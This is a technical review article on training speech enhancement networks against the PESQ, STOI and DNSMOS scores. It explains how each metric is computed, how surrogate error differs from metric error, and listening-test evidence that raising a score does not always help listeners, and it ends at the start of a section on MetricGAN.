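# Speech enhancement trained to maximize PESQ, STOI and DNSMOS scores

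## Speech enhancement and the PESQ, STOI and DNSMOS scores

Speech enhancement processes a noisy speech recording to improve its quality or intelligibility. Telephones, hearing aids and video-call software use it to remove the sound of traffic, fans or other people's conversations while keeping the talker's voice. Engineers designed such systems by hand for decades. Methods that learn from data, most recently deep neural networks, gradually overtook them (Leglaive, Fraticelli and colleagues, 2024, *Objective and subjective evaluation of speech enhancement methods in the UDASE task*).

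Quality is how pleasant and natural the speech sounds, and intelligibility is how many words a listener gets right. Listening tests are the most reliable way to measure either, but they are slow, so researchers mostly compute scores instead. PESQ and DNSMOS estimate quality, and STOI estimates intelligibility. Since about 2017, many researchers have also trained their systems to raise these scores directly. Whether this makes the speech sound better depends a good deal on how each score works.

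### From a noisy recording to an enhanced one

A four-second recording of a woman talking in a café, sampled 16,000 times per second, is a list of 64,000 numbers, each the sum of her voice and the noise at that instant. An enhancer, the network that turns noisy speech into enhanced speech, usually begins by cutting this list into short overlapping frames and computing which frequencies each frame contains. In *The PESQetarian*, de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) use frames of 510 samples (about 32 milliseconds), start a new frame every 128 samples and keep 256 frequencies per frame. With these settings, the café recording becomes a grid of roughly 500 by 256 cells, called a spectrogram. Each cell holds a complex number whose magnitude is the strength of that frequency at that moment. The woman's vowels appear as stacks of horizontal stripes, a dropped spoon as a vertical line, and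 the refrigerator's hum as an unbroken stripe along the bottom.

Some enhancers apply a mask. The network outputs one number per cell, usually between 0 and 1, and multiplies the noisy cell by it. A cell on one of the voice's stripes might get 0.95, and a cell between two stripes 0.1. *An Algorithm for Intelligibility Prediction of Time–Frequency Weighted Noisy Speech* (Taal, Hendriks and colleagues, 2011) describes the textbook case, the ideal binary mask, which is 1 wherever the speech exceeds the noise by a chosen number of decibels and 0 everywhere else. It is called "ideal" because computing it requires the speech and the noise separately, which nobody has in practice. In listening tests that Taal and colleagues reuse, a well-chosen mask made noisy speech fully intelligible even where the input was essentially pure noise.

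Other enhancers use mapping, in which the network outputs the clean spectrogram directly. De Oliveira and colleagues trained one that takes in the real and imaginary parts of every cell and outputs new ones, so it can correct the phase as well as the magnitude. With either method, an inverse transform turns the spectrogram back into a waveform.

To train the network, researchers need the clean recording $s$ that belongs to each noisy one. Such a recording rarely exists for real noisy speech, because a microphone in a café picks up the voice and the room together. Researchers therefore record speech and noise separately and add them on a computer. VoiceBank-DEMAND, the public dataset used for most of the PESQ records in this field, consists of such pairs. According to de Oliveira and colleagues, its signal-to-noise ratios are 0, 5, 10 and 15 decibels for training and 2.5, 7.5, 12.5 and 17.5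 decibels for testing, and the test set has types of noise that do not occur in the training set.

The usual loss is the squared difference between the enhanced waveform $\hat s$ and the clean one, over all $N$ samples:

$$\mathcal{L}(s,\hat s)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-\hat s_i)^2$$

This loss is easy to compute and minimize, but it matches hearing poorly. Suppose an enhancer returns the woman's voice perfectly clean but at half the amplitude. The error is then half the signal and has a quarter of its energy, so the loss is as large as for a full-volume recording with café noise only 6 decibels below the voice. A listener who turned up the volume on the quiet file would hear nothing wrong with it.

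SI-SDR, the scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio, removes this particular fault. Le Roux, Wisdom and colleagues (2018), in *SDR*, proposed it because, they argued, researchers were misusing an older and more complicated ratio and getting misleading results. It first scales the clean speech to fit the output as closely as possible, and then compares the energy of the scaled speech with the energy of whatever remains:

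$$\text{SI-SDR}(s,\hat s)=10\log_{10}\frac{\|\beta s\|^2}{\|\hat s-\beta s\|^2},\qquad \beta=\frac{\langle \hat s,s\rangle}{\|s\|^2}$$

At an SI-SDR of 0 decibels, the error has as much energy as the speech, and at 20 decibels it has a hundredth as much. The ratio has no upper or lower limit. The half-volume file has no remaining error, so its SI-SDR is infinite. *On Loss Functions for Supervised Monaural Time-Domain Speech Enhancement* uses the negative of this ratio as its training loss. *Voice Signal Processing for Machine Learning. The Case of Speaker Isolation* (2024) points out that a network can lower some losses merely by changing the volume of its output, but can't improve its SI-SDR that way. The same work also notes a weakness, which is that SI-SDR treats the utterance as one long vector. A single click with as much energy as all the speech therefore lowers the ratio to about 0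 decibels, even though nearly every word is intact.

### How listeners rate speech

SI-SDR does not model human hearing. Quality scores are designed to match the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings of a recording, usually from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, describes the basic rating test in Recommendation P.800 and adapts it for paid online listeners in P.808.

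An enhancement system can remove noise and damage the voice at the same time, and a single quality rating can't separate these effects. ITU's Recommendation P.835 therefore specifies three ratings for each clip: the speech signal (SIG), the background noise (BAK) and the overall quality (OVRL). *DNSMOS P.835* (Reddy, Gopal and Cutler, 2021) reprints such ratings from the third Deep Noise Suppression Challenge, a competition for enhancement systems. The unprocessed noisy clips had average ratings of 3.89 for speech, 2.60 for background and 2.77 overall. The best of the 19 teams raised the background rating by 2.05 points and the overall rating by 1.01, but didn't change the speech rating. Another team raised the background rating by a full point, but its speech rating fell by 1.03, and listeners rated its clips slightly lower overall than the unprocessed ones. No team improved the speech rating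 by more than 0.03, which is within the margin of error.

Leglaive and colleagues ran such a test with 32 people in a soundproof booth at the University of Sheffield. Each person heard 32 short clips in five versions, the noisy original and the outputs of four enhancers, all set to the same loudness. They heard each version three times, once attending only to the speech and rating how natural it sounded, once attending only to the background and rating how intrusive it was, and once rating the whole clip. In half of the sessions, listeners rated the background first, in case the order influenced the ratings. Before the main test, they practised on 48 prepared examples that covered the full range from bad to good, so that they would all use the rating scale in roughly the same way. The main test took each person four sessions of about 20 minutes, which adds up to about 43 hours of listening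 across all 32 people.

Listening tests are good for ranking systems but much less reliable for grading a single clip. *DNSMOS* (Reddy, Gopal and Cutler, 2020) reports that two rounds of P.808 ratings of the same clips correlate at only about 0.5, but above 0.9 when the ratings are averaged over all the clips from each system.

Training an enhancer requires grades for a vast number of individual utterances. The network's outputs change with every training step, so ratings of earlier outputs may not hold for the current ones. A panel of listeners can't rate the new audio fast enough, but a score can be computed in a fraction of a second.

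### PESQ

PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) predicts MOS by comparing processed speech with the clean original. PESQ, STOI and SI-SDR are intrusive metrics, meaning they need the clean recording as a reference. Non-intrusive metrics need only the processed recording.

The calculation starts with level alignment, which scales both recordings to a common level so that a quieter copy isn't penalized. The scaling relies on total power, and de Oliveira and colleagues found that one loud click distorts it. Time alignment then estimates the delay between the two recordings, which in a telephone network can change during a call. Next, a filter imitates the frequency response of a telephone handset.

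Next comes the auditory transform. It regroups the spectrum of each frame into bands that follow the ear's own resolution, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, and converts the power in each band into perceived loudness. The result is a loudness map of each recording. Subtracting one map from the other gives the disturbances, and differences too faint to hear beside louder sounds count as zero. PESQ adds the disturbances up over frequency and then over time, with extra weight on the worst stretches. It keeps two totals. $D$ counts all audible differences, and $A$ gives added sounds more weight than missing ones. A raw score combines them:

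$$\text{raw}=4.5-0.1\,D-0.0309\,A$$

The last step maps the raw score to the MOS scale with an S-shaped curve. In the wideband version, which most papers on enhancement use, the curve is

$$\text{PESQ}=0.999+\frac{4}{1+e^{-1.3669\,\text{raw}+3.8224}}$$

Two identical recordings have no disturbance, so they get a raw score of 4.5 and a PESQ of 4.64, the top of the wideband range. The bottom is 1.04. A raw score of 3 becomes a PESQ of about 3.3. De Oliveira and colleagues measured an average PESQ of 1.97 for the noisy test files of VoiceBank-DEMAND, which is a useful baseline for judging claims of 3 or more.

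"PESQ" refers to a family of scores. *Navigating PESQ* (Torcoli, Halimeh and Habets, 2025) distinguishes the original narrowband raw score, a narrowband version on the MOS scale, and the wideband version, which covers 50 to 7,000 hertz. On its test audio, the narrowband raw score and the wideband score for the same file differed by as much as 1.86 points. In 2018, more than a decade after the wideband standard's first edition, ITU acknowledged that the standard's filter coefficients were wrong and that its scores were on average about 0.8 points below listeners' ratings. Almost nobody adopted the correction, because no public program included it until Torcoli and colleagues wrote one. PESQ values from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same version.

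The designers of PESQ built it for telephones. ITU (2001) approved it on 23 February of that year as a method for narrowband telephone networks and speech codecs, the programs that compress a voice for transmission. Aalto University's *Objective quality evaluation*, a chapter of its speech-processing textbook, lists the kinds of damage for which PESQ gives reliable predictions, including transmission errors, lost packets, repeated encoding, varying delay and noise at the sender's end. The output of a neural network that rewrites the spectrogram cell by cell differs from these, but PESQ still does fairly well on it if the network wasn't trained on PESQ. In 2020, Reddy and colleagues compared enhancement systems by their average scores and found a correlation of 0.78 between PESQ and listeners' ratings. They also noticed a group of systems that listeners rated well and PESQ rated badly, which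 suggests that some artifacts lower PESQ scores more than they bother listeners.

ITU has since withdrawn the standard. According to the notice on ITU's *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001), it was deleted on 5 January 2024, but Torcoli and colleagues date the withdrawal to 2018, the year of the last correction. The replacement is POLQA (Perceptual Objective Listening Quality Analysis, Recommendation P.863), also an intrusive metric. According to Hines (2015), it covers a wider band of frequencies and addresses PESQ's limitations with time alignment and warped speech. The gain for noise suppression appears small, since POLQA's correlation with listeners was 0.79 in the same comparison by Reddy and colleagues. ITU's scope text for POLQA states that it cannot replace listening tests. Researchers have mostly kept using PESQ. For 2024, Torcoli and colleagues counted over 4,600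 Google Scholar results mentioning PESQ and little more than 100 mentioning POLQA. They attribute the difference mainly to the free programs that compute PESQ.

### STOI

STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) measures how closely the rise and fall of loudness in the processed speech follows that of the clean speech. Taal and colleagues designed it because older intelligibility measures failed on processed speech. Some predicted that simple noise reduction would help people understand speech, but in listening experiments it generally did not.

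STOI first resamples both recordings to 10,000 samples per second and cuts them into half-overlapping frames of 256 samples. It drops every frame in which the clean speech is more than 40 decibels quieter than in its loudest frame, because silent frames contain no words. It then groups the frequencies of each remaining frame into 15 bands, each a third of an octave wide, with centres from 150 hertz to about 4,300 hertz, and computes the magnitude in each band. The magnitudes from successive frames form each band's envelope, a curve of its strength over time.

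STOI compares these envelopes in segments of 30 frames, or 384 milliseconds. The length is a compromise. Over a whole sentence, a few loud syllables would dominate the comparison. Over 20 or 30 milliseconds, the slow fluctuations that carry much of the intelligibility would not fit in. Let $c(n)$ be the clean envelope in one band and one segment, and $p(n)$ the processed one, with $n$ running from 1 to 30. The processed envelope is scaled to the same energy as the clean one and then clipped from above:

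$$p'(n)=\min\left(\frac{\|c\|}{\|p\|}\,p(n),\ \left(1+10^{15/20}\right)c(n)\right)$$

The factor on the right is about 6.6. If the clean envelope in a short pause is 0.1 and the scaled processed envelope is 3, clipping brings the 3 down to 0.66. The reasoning is that a moment which noise has already ruined cannot get any less intelligible, so further noise there should not lower the score. The score for the segment is the ordinary correlation coefficient of the two envelopes, with bars for averages over the segment:

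$$d=\frac{\sum_n\left(c(n)-\bar c\right)\left(p'(n)-\bar p'\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_n\left(c(n)-\bar c\right)^2\ \sum_n\left(p'(n)-\bar p'\right)^2}}$$

STOI is the average of $d$ over all 15 bands and all $M$ segments:

$$\text{STOI}=\frac{1}{15M}\sum_{j=1}^{15}\sum_{m=1}^{M}d_{j,m}$$

In practice, STOI scores lie between 0 and 1, but they are not percentages of words understood. Taal and colleagues claim only that the score should rise with intelligibility. In three listening experiments, it generally tracked intelligibility better than five other measures did.

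STOI cannot measure the balance between frequency bands because it scales each band separately. An enhancer could make the highest band ten times too strong throughout the recording and still score a perfect 1, even though the voice would sound piercing with every word intact. A later variant, ESTOI, compares whole 400-millisecond spectrograms. *An Algorithm for Predicting the Intelligibility of Speech Masked by Modulated Noise* explains that ESTOI therefore doesn't assume the bands are independent.

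### DNSMOS

PESQ and STOI are hand-written formulas, while DNSMOS is a neural network that predicts listener ratings from the processed audio alone. Researchers at Microsoft built it to rank noise suppressors on real recordings, which have no clean reference.

For the first version, Reddy and colleagues ran 600 noisy clips through more than 200 noise-suppression methods and collected online ratings over several months, which gave them about 120,000 rated clips. The network takes in a spectrogram of nine seconds of audio and outputs one MOS. When averaged per system, its predictions correlated with listeners' ratings at 0.93, well above PESQ and POLQA, and far above the older signal-to-distortion ratio at 0.23. The training clips were mostly unemotional English, and the basic network did worse on a later challenge with emotional speech, other languages and singing. Its rank correlation there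 was 0.65 overall and 0.36 for singing. The team then trained a second network of the same design on a mixture of the human ratings and the first network's predictions, which smoothed out some of the noise in the ratings. This raised the rank correlation to 0.90 overall and 0.61 for singing.

The P.835 version of 2021, the one that most later work uses, outputs SIG, BAK and OVRL. Reddy and colleagues trained it on about 30,000 clips, or 75 hours, from the third Deep Noise Suppression Challenge and from Microsoft's own suppressors. The input is again a spectrogram of nine seconds, with 900 frames of 161 frequencies. Speech quality turned out to be the hardest to predict, so they trained a separate network for SIG alone. They tested the result on 850 new clips and 17 suppressors:

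| Correlation with listeners | SIG | BAK | OVRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged per suppressor | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Per clip | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

People quote the upper row, but the lower row is more relevant to training, where an enhancer is scored one clip at a time. The clip-level figures come from only two suppressors, though each clip has 30 ratings instead of the usual five.

DNSMOS has several limitations as a training target. Most of the speech and overall ratings in its training data fall between 3 and 4, so it had few examples of the excellent speech that an optimizer is trying to produce. Its scores also depend on volume, because listeners rate quiet clips lower and Reddy and colleagues left the input unnormalized so that the network would learn this. Leglaive and colleagues found the effect strong enough that they set all audio to the same loudness before scoring it. They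 also obtained a SIG of 2.86 for pure white noise, and a lower OVRL for clean reference speech than for the output of several enhancers. And because DNSMOS uses no reference, it doesn't measure whether the output preserves what the talker said, so an enhancer that replaced her words with others in the same clear voice could score just as well.

### Gradients, and two kinds of error

A network learns by gradient descent. The training program works out which small changes to each output would reduce the loss and adjusts the network accordingly, so a score can serve as the loss only if it has a usable gradient.

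| Score | Clean reference | Estimates | Usual range | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI-SDR | needed | signal error | unlimited, in decibels | yes |
| STOI | needed | intelligibility | 0 to 1 | yes |
| PESQ (wideband) | needed | quality | 1.04 to 4.64 | no |
| DNSMOS P.835 | not needed | SIG, BAK, OVRL | 1 to 5 | yes, with access to the network |

SI-SDR consists of sums, products and a logarithm, so its gradient can always be computed. STOI has a kink where clipping begins, but gradient methods can handle that, and its removal of silent frames depends only on the clean recording, not on the enhanced speech. PESQ is harder to use because some of its steps, such as searching for a time-alignment delay, have no gradient. DNSMOS is a neural network, so anyone with a copy can compute its gradients, but Microsoft first offered both versions as an online service that returned only a score.

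de Oliveira and colleagues list the ways around this for PESQ. Researchers have rewritten it in a differentiable form, used reinforcement learning, which needs only the score itself, or trained a surrogate, a differentiable network that imitates the metric and supplies gradients in its place. Two different errors can then creep in. Surrogate error is the difference between the surrogate's output and the metric it imitates. Metric error is the difference between the metric's score and what listeners report. An invented example with two enhanced versions of the café recording keeps them apart:

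| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners' MOS | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| PESQ | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Surrogate's output | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Surrogate error | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Metric error | −0.8 | +1.0 |

Training moves the enhancer towards version B, which listeners like much less. Even a surrogate with zero error would score B higher, at 3.4 to 2.8, because it would reproduce PESQ's misranking.

Torcoli and colleagues give real figures for both kinds of error. Scores from torch-pesq, a public rewrite of PESQ in differentiable form, differ from those of ITU's own program by 0.14 points (root mean square), and by much more for a few files. Torch-pesq is not a trained imitator, but its error is of the same kind. The metric error that ITU acknowledged in 2018 is larger, at 0.8 points. Size alone is a poor guide to harm, though. If PESQ were 0.8 points too low for every recording, the ranking would stay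 the same and training would not suffer. In Torcoli and colleagues' tests, the correction hardly changed the correlation with listeners' ratings. Metric error does harm when it varies between outputs, as in the table, because an enhancer can then raise its score by moving to wherever the error is most favourable.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which de Oliveira and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" and trace to monetary policy. The published correlations for speech scores describe recordings that existed at the time of the listening test, mostly from systems trained for some other goal. An enhancer trained on the score keeps producing new kinds of output and learns to favor those that score well, whatever the reason.

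In two listening tests on enhanced speech, Torcoli and colleagues found that the correlation of PESQ with listeners' ratings was 0.73 or higher however they computed it. In another test, which included a system optimized on PESQ, it was 0.28. The tests used different material and systems, so some of the drop may have other causes, but Torcoli and colleagues attribute it to overfitting on PESQ. A common safeguard is to evaluate with a held-out metric, one that played no part in training. This helps only to the extent that the metric's errors differ from those of the metric used in the loss. POLQA, for example, may share errors with PESQ because both make a perceptual comparison with a clean reference.

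## Training for STOI

STOI has a usable gradient, so an enhancer can train on it directly, without a surrogate. This nearly removes surrogate error but leaves metric error, which here is the gap between the STOI score and how many words listeners understand. Several groups tried this around 2018. They disagreed about whether training on STOI raises the score more than training on squared error does, and few of them ran listening tests.

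### Turning the score into a loss

The loss is the negative of the STOI score, averaged over a batch of $U$ utterances:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{U}\sum_{u=1}^{U}\text{STOI}(s_u,\hat s_u)$$

Most of the steps between the enhanced waveform and the score are easy to differentiate. The Fourier transform is a weighted sum, the magnitude in a band is the square root of a sum of squares, and the scaling, correlation and averaging are ordinary arithmetic. The clipping step has a kink, but this adds little work. In *On the Deficiency of Intelligibility Metrics as Proxies for Subjective Intelligibility*, López-Espejo, Edraki and colleagues (2023) say that differentiating it takes about as much work as differentiating the ReLU, a standard neural network component with the same kind of kink.

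Researchers have implemented the loss in different ways. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-End Waveform Utterance Enhancement for Direct Evaluation Metrics Optimization*, kept every step and computed the gradient with automatic differentiation. López-Espejo and colleagues removed the silent stretches from the training recordings beforehand rather than inside the loss. Kolbæk, Tan and Jensen (2018), in *Monaural Speech Enhancement using Deep Neural Networks*, left out the clipping. Without clipping, scaling the envelopes to equal energy has no effect, because correlation doesn't depend on volume, so STOI reduces to the correlation $d$ between the clean and enhanced envelopes. They justify this with earlier studies in which leaving out the clipping rarely changed how well STOI worked.

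The gradient of the simpler version can be derived by hand, which made it possible to check that training wouldn't stall. For an output of a given strength, the gradient's length is proportional to $\sqrt{1-d^2}$. It is greatest when the envelopes are uncorrelated and falls to zero only when they match perfectly or are exact mirror images.

The length of the audio was a bigger obstacle than the derivatives. Many enhancers then processed one short frame at a time. An earlier enhancer by Fu and colleagues took in 512 samples, or 32 milliseconds, while STOI correlates envelopes over 384 milliseconds and then averages over the recording. Enhancers worked frame by frame partly because they used fully connected layers, which multiply the input by a fixed-shape matrix and so accept only one input length. Fu and colleagues later built an enhancer entirely from convolutional layers, which slide short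 filters along the waveform and can process an utterance of any length in one pass. A 384-millisecond segment is enough to compute the correlations, though, and Kolbæk and colleagues used networks that output 30 frames at once and averaged the overlapping results.

### Higher STOI, lower PESQ

For their main experiment, Fu and colleagues used 480 short Mandarin sentences, all spoken by one person. They mixed 280 of them with 100 types of noise for training and tested on 140 others with engine, street and white noise, none of which the enhancer had met. The network, with about 300,000 weights, stayed the same throughout, and only the loss changed. The scores are averages over six noise levels from −6 to 9 decibels:

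| Training loss | STOI | PESQ |
|---|---|---|
| none (noisy speech) | 0.777 | 1.34 |
| squared error of the waveform | 0.836 | 2.04 |
| STOI | 0.865 | 1.75 |
| squared error and STOI | 0.860 | 1.99 |

The PESQ values are evidently on the older raw scale, since the noisy speech at −6 decibels scored 0.945, below the wideband minimum. In an experiment with English sentences from many speakers, switching the training objective from squared error to STOI also raised STOI, from 0.739 to 0.779, and lowered PESQ, from 2.15 to 1.94.

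The training did not use PESQ, which served as a held-out metric. Spectrograms of the output show why PESQ fell. Sound above STOI's highest band, near 4,300 hertz, does not affect the STOI score, and the enhancer removed most of it, although the recordings reached 8,000 hertz. The enhancer also left noise in the pauses, which STOI discards. Even during speech, the loss did little to penalize steady noise, because adding a constant to an envelope does not change its correlation with another envelope.

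The combined loss adds the squared error of the waveform, with a weight of 100 to bring the two terms to a similar scale:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{U}\sum_{u=1}^{U}\left(\frac{100}{L_u}\|s_u-\hat s_u\|^2-\text{STOI}(s_u,\hat s_u)\right)$$

Here $L_u$ is the number of samples in the utterance. The first term covers the regions that STOI leaves out, and it recovered most of the lost PESQ while lowering STOI by less than 0.01.

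Fu and colleagues also tried a version that applied squared error only in the pauses and left the speech to STOI. The target in a pause is close to zero, and STOI doesn't depend on volume, so the enhancer learned to turn the whole output down. The result resembled the noisy STOI-trained speech, only much quieter. This is a small, clear case of Goodhart's law. It didn't require a flaw in the optimizer, because the quiet output was a good solution to the loss as written.

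### The listening test

Twenty native Mandarin speakers with normal hearing then listened to sentences in engine and street noise. Each heard only one noise level, −3 or −6 decibels, and ten sentences for each combination of noise and processing. They repeated aloud what they understood and rated the quality from 1 to 5.

All three enhancers improved the quality ratings over the noisy speech, but intelligibility was harder to improve. Listeners understood the STOI-trained speech better than speech from the squared-error enhancer, but rated the STOI-trained speech lower for quality. The enhancer trained with the combined loss did best on both measures. At −3 decibels the differences in intelligibility were small because listeners already understood about 80 percent of the words in the unprocessed speech. At −6 decibels Fu and colleagues report a significant improvement (p < 0.05), but they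 don't specify in the text whether it is over the noisy speech or the squared-error enhancer.

*MetricGAN* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2019) cites this test as showing that training on squared error combined with STOI can further increase intelligibility. That summary is fair, but it omits that the panel was small, the effect was significant at only one noise level, and the enhancer had trained on the voice it was tested on. Enhancers in telephones and many other devices have to handle voices that were not in their training data.

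The team also ran the enhanced sentences through Google's speech recognizer, which had played no part in training. The recognizer made more word errors on speech from the STOI-only enhancer than on speech from the squared-error one, probably because of the leftover noise. The combined loss again did best, with the fewest errors. In both checks, adding STOI to squared error worked better than using STOI alone.

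### When squared error does just as well

Kolbæk and colleagues asked a narrower question, which was whether a STOI loss raises STOI more than squared error does if everything else is equal. They trained 15 small networks, one for each of STOI's frequency bands, on 37 hours of read English from the *Wall Street Journal* corpus. Each network output gains between 0 and 1 for the noisy envelope in its band. One set of networks maximized the correlation with the clean envelope, and the other minimized the squared difference from the same envelope. Averaged over input levels of −5, 0 and 5 decibels, the STOI scores were:

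| Noise | Noisy speech | Trained on correlation | Trained on squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-shaped | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Babble | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Cafeteria | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Street | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Networks trained with the approximate STOI loss did not beat the baseline on real STOI. They led by at most 0.02 on the correlation they were trained to maximize, and that lead vanished in the real STOI, computed after the envelopes were turned back into sound. The gains from the two sets of networks correlated above 0.9, so the networks were doing much the same thing to the noise. A conventional network trained on the squared error of spectral magnitudes scored about as well. There was no listening test, so these results concern STOI alone.

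The same researchers then looked for a mathematical reason. Kolbæk, Tan and Jensen (2018), in *On the Relationship Between Short-Time Objective Intelligibility and … Mean-Square Error*, compare the best possible output under each loss. An enhancer can't know the clean envelope $a$, because many clean envelopes could lie behind the same noisy one, $r$. The squared error is lowest on average if the enhancer outputs the mean of these candidates, weighted by their probability. The correlation is highest on average if it first subtracts each candidate's own average $\bar a$, scales the remainder to unit length, and only then takes the mean:

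$$\hat a_{\text{MSE}}=\mathbb{E}\left[a\mid r\right],\qquad \hat a_{\text{corr}}\propto\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{a-\bar a}{\|a-\bar a\|}\,\Big|\,r\right]$$

Subtracting the average makes no difference to a correlation, so the two differ only in the division by $\|a-\bar a\|$, the size of the candidate's swings. In an invented example with three frames, the clean envelope is equally likely to be (9, 1, 5) or (5, 6, 4). The mean is (7, 3.5, 4.5), which mostly follows the first candidate because its swings are larger. Its correlation with the two candidates averages 0.35. The output (6, 5, 4) has a larger squared error on average, but its correlation with each candidate is 0.5. With envelopes this short, different outputs minimize the two losses.

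The difference shrinks as the number of frames grows. If the frames vary independently given the noisy speech, the size of a candidate's swings is the combined result of many independent contributions, so by the law of large numbers it is nearly the same for every candidate. Dividing all candidates by nearly the same number only rescales their mean, which doesn't affect the correlation. The output that minimizes squared error then also maximizes the correlation.

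The proof assumes that the frames are conditionally independent and the envelope is infinitely long. It also uses correlation as a proxy for STOI and applies to ideal estimators, which a trained network can only approximate. Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because neighbouring frames share half their samples and speech changes slowly compared with the length of a frame. Kolbæk and colleagues point out that most classical enhancement methods also assume independence.

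Kolbæk and colleagues tested the length requirement by training eight pairs of systems on envelopes of 4 to 80 frames, or about 50 milliseconds to one second. STOI uses 30 frames. From 15 frames upward, the STOI scores of the two systems in a pair differed by no more than 0.01. At 4 frames, the squared-error system scored higher on STOI, by 0.02 or 0.03 in most noises. They suspect the cause was a poorly chosen learning rate (the step size in gradient descent), since they had tuned it only for 30 frames.

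The learning rate may also explain why other groups found a gain. The gradients of the two losses differ greatly in size, and the best learning rate for correlation was 200 times the best one for squared error. Kolbæk and colleagues note that none of the other studies they reviewed, including that of Fu and colleagues, reported a separate rate for each loss. A baseline trained at the wrong rate would make the STOI loss look better than it is. Fu and colleagues instead attribute the lack of a gain to the approximation and to the short segments, which can't exploit the continuity of speech over a whole utterance.

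The baseline's loss function probably matters more than either of these differences. The proof concerns the squared error of spectral magnitudes, but the baseline of Fu and colleagues minimized the squared error of the waveform, which also penalizes errors in phase and timing that barely affect STOI. A STOI loss can therefore beat that baseline without contradicting the proof. The scores of López-Espejo and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained one convolutional network on several losses, with a separate learning rate for each. In noises used in training, the STOI-trained version scored 0.85 at −5 decibels, compared with 0.83 for a version trained on SI-SDR, another waveform loss. At 5 decibels both scored 0.94. STOI training therefore seems to give a real gain of a few hundredths over a waveform loss in heavy noise, but a good magnitude loss might give the same gain.

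### When the score rises and understanding doesn't

Whether a gain of a few hundredths in STOI helps listeners depends on how accurately STOI predicts intelligibility, which López-Espejo and colleagues measured in a listening test. They left out the STOI-trained enhancer and tested three others, trained on SI-SDR, on SI-SDR with extra weight on high frequencies, and on a mixture of SI-SDR and STGI. STGI, the spectro-temporal glimpsing index, is a newer intelligibility score that counts how many of the rhythmic and spectral patterns of the clean speech are still recognizable. The mixture puts most of its weight on STGI when the speech is hard to understand. The test therefore gives direct evidence about training on an intelligibility score, STGI, but for STOI it shows only how well the score predicts understanding.

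Twenty-six native Danish speakers listened over headphones to nonsensical but grammatical five-word sentences and picked each word from ten options on a screen. They heard two kinds of enhancer. The general models had trained on English speech in many noises. The matched models had trained on Danish in exactly the noise and at exactly the level of the test, with some final training on the test speaker's own voice. For the enhancer trained on the STGI mixture, the scores and the listeners' results compare as follows:

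| Model and noise | STOI, noisy to enhanced | STGI, noisy to enhanced | Words understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, speech-shaped, −10 dB | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.23 to 0.60 | no significant change |
| General, speech-shaped, −5 dB | 0.57 to 0.76 | 0.46 to 0.82 | no significant change |
| General, café, −10 dB | 0.50 to 0.52 | 0.42 to 0.53 | significantly fewer |
| General, café, −5 dB | 0.63 to 0.72 | 0.69 to 0.81 | significantly fewer |
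| Matched, speech-shaped, −10 dB | 0.49 to 0.65 | 0.23 to 0.76 | no significant change |
| Matched, speech-shaped, −5 dB | 0.57 to 0.81 | 0.45 to 0.96 | significantly more |
| Matched, café, −10 dB | 0.52 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.58 | significantly fewer |
| Matched, café, −5 dB | 0.62 to 0.80 | 0.66 to 0.92 | no significant change |

Both scores rose in all eight rows, but listeners understood more in only one. The two SI-SDR enhancers also helped only in that condition, and the general version of the plain SI-SDR enhancer made café speech at −5 decibels harder to understand. Optimizing an intelligibility score therefore did not prevent a loss of intelligibility. If anything, the enhancer trained on such a score reduced intelligibility more in café noise than the others did.

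The scores still ranked noise conditions much as listeners did when López-Espejo and colleagues held the processing fixed. But when they held the noise fixed and compared processing methods, as a training loss has to do, the scores agreed only weakly with listeners, and in café noise they often reversed the listeners' ranking. Each ranking rests on only four points, so the exact coefficients mean little.

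One plausible explanation is that an enhancer removes some faint but usable speech along with the noise. The output then follows the clean envelope more closely on average, which raises the score, but the remaining cues to a particular consonant are lost. The brain is good at separating speech from noise, and the unprocessed recording retains more of the cues it can use.

Other tests had similar results, but they too used STOI only for evaluation. López-Espejo and colleagues describe two studies by Gelderblom and colleagues, from 2017 and 2019, that found a similar discrepancy for enhancers trained on ordinary squared error. *French Listening Tests for the Assessment of Intelligibility, Quality, and Identity* (2025) compared three automatic measures of intelligibility, including STOI, with listeners' results on muffled speech recorded through the talker's body, and no correlation exceeded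 0.57. In *Study on the Correlation between Objective Evaluations and Subjective Speech Quality* (2023), STOI correlated better with listeners' ratings of quality than with their ratings of intelligibility, and the word error rate of a speech recognizer tracked intelligibility best. These findings show that STOI has considerable metric error on processed speech, but not how much worse the error becomes when an enhancer is trained on STOI.

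Evidence on that point is scarce because listening tests are rare in this field, as *On the Predictive Power of Objective Intelligibility Metrics for the Subjective Performance* (2023) notes. Besides the Mandarin test, there is one in *DNN-based Source Enhancement to Increase Objective Sound Quality Assessment Score* (2018), which *MetricGAN* lists among the work that optimizes STOI. Listeners tried to identify 50 unfamiliar words in noise at 6 decibels, and they did significantly better with an enhancer trained on an objective score than with a conventionally trained one. This result doesn't establish a gain over the noisy recording.

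The clearest successes come from a different task, near-end enhancement, which modifies clean speech before it is played instead of removing noise from a mixture. A railway station, for example, can process an announcement so that passengers will understand it over the noise of the platform. *iMetricGAN* (2020) trained such a system on intelligibility metrics and entered it in an international challenge, where the organizers added the noise and reverberation. In every condition, native English, German and Spanish listeners understood significantly more words than they did from the unmodified speech.

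The difference between the tasks may explain the difference in results. In near-end enhancement, the listener hears intact speech with ordinary noise on top, and intelligibility metrics predict the effect of that noise fairly well. A noise remover produces gaps and distortions of its own, and the metrics predict their effect poorly. Artifacts still matter in the near-end task, though. In *Multi-Metric Optimization using Generative Adversarial Networks for Near-End Speech Intelligibility Enhancement* (2021), adding quality metrics to the intelligibility metrics in training helped listeners understand more words, probably because it suppressed audible artifacts.

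## MetricGAN and the frozen predictor before it

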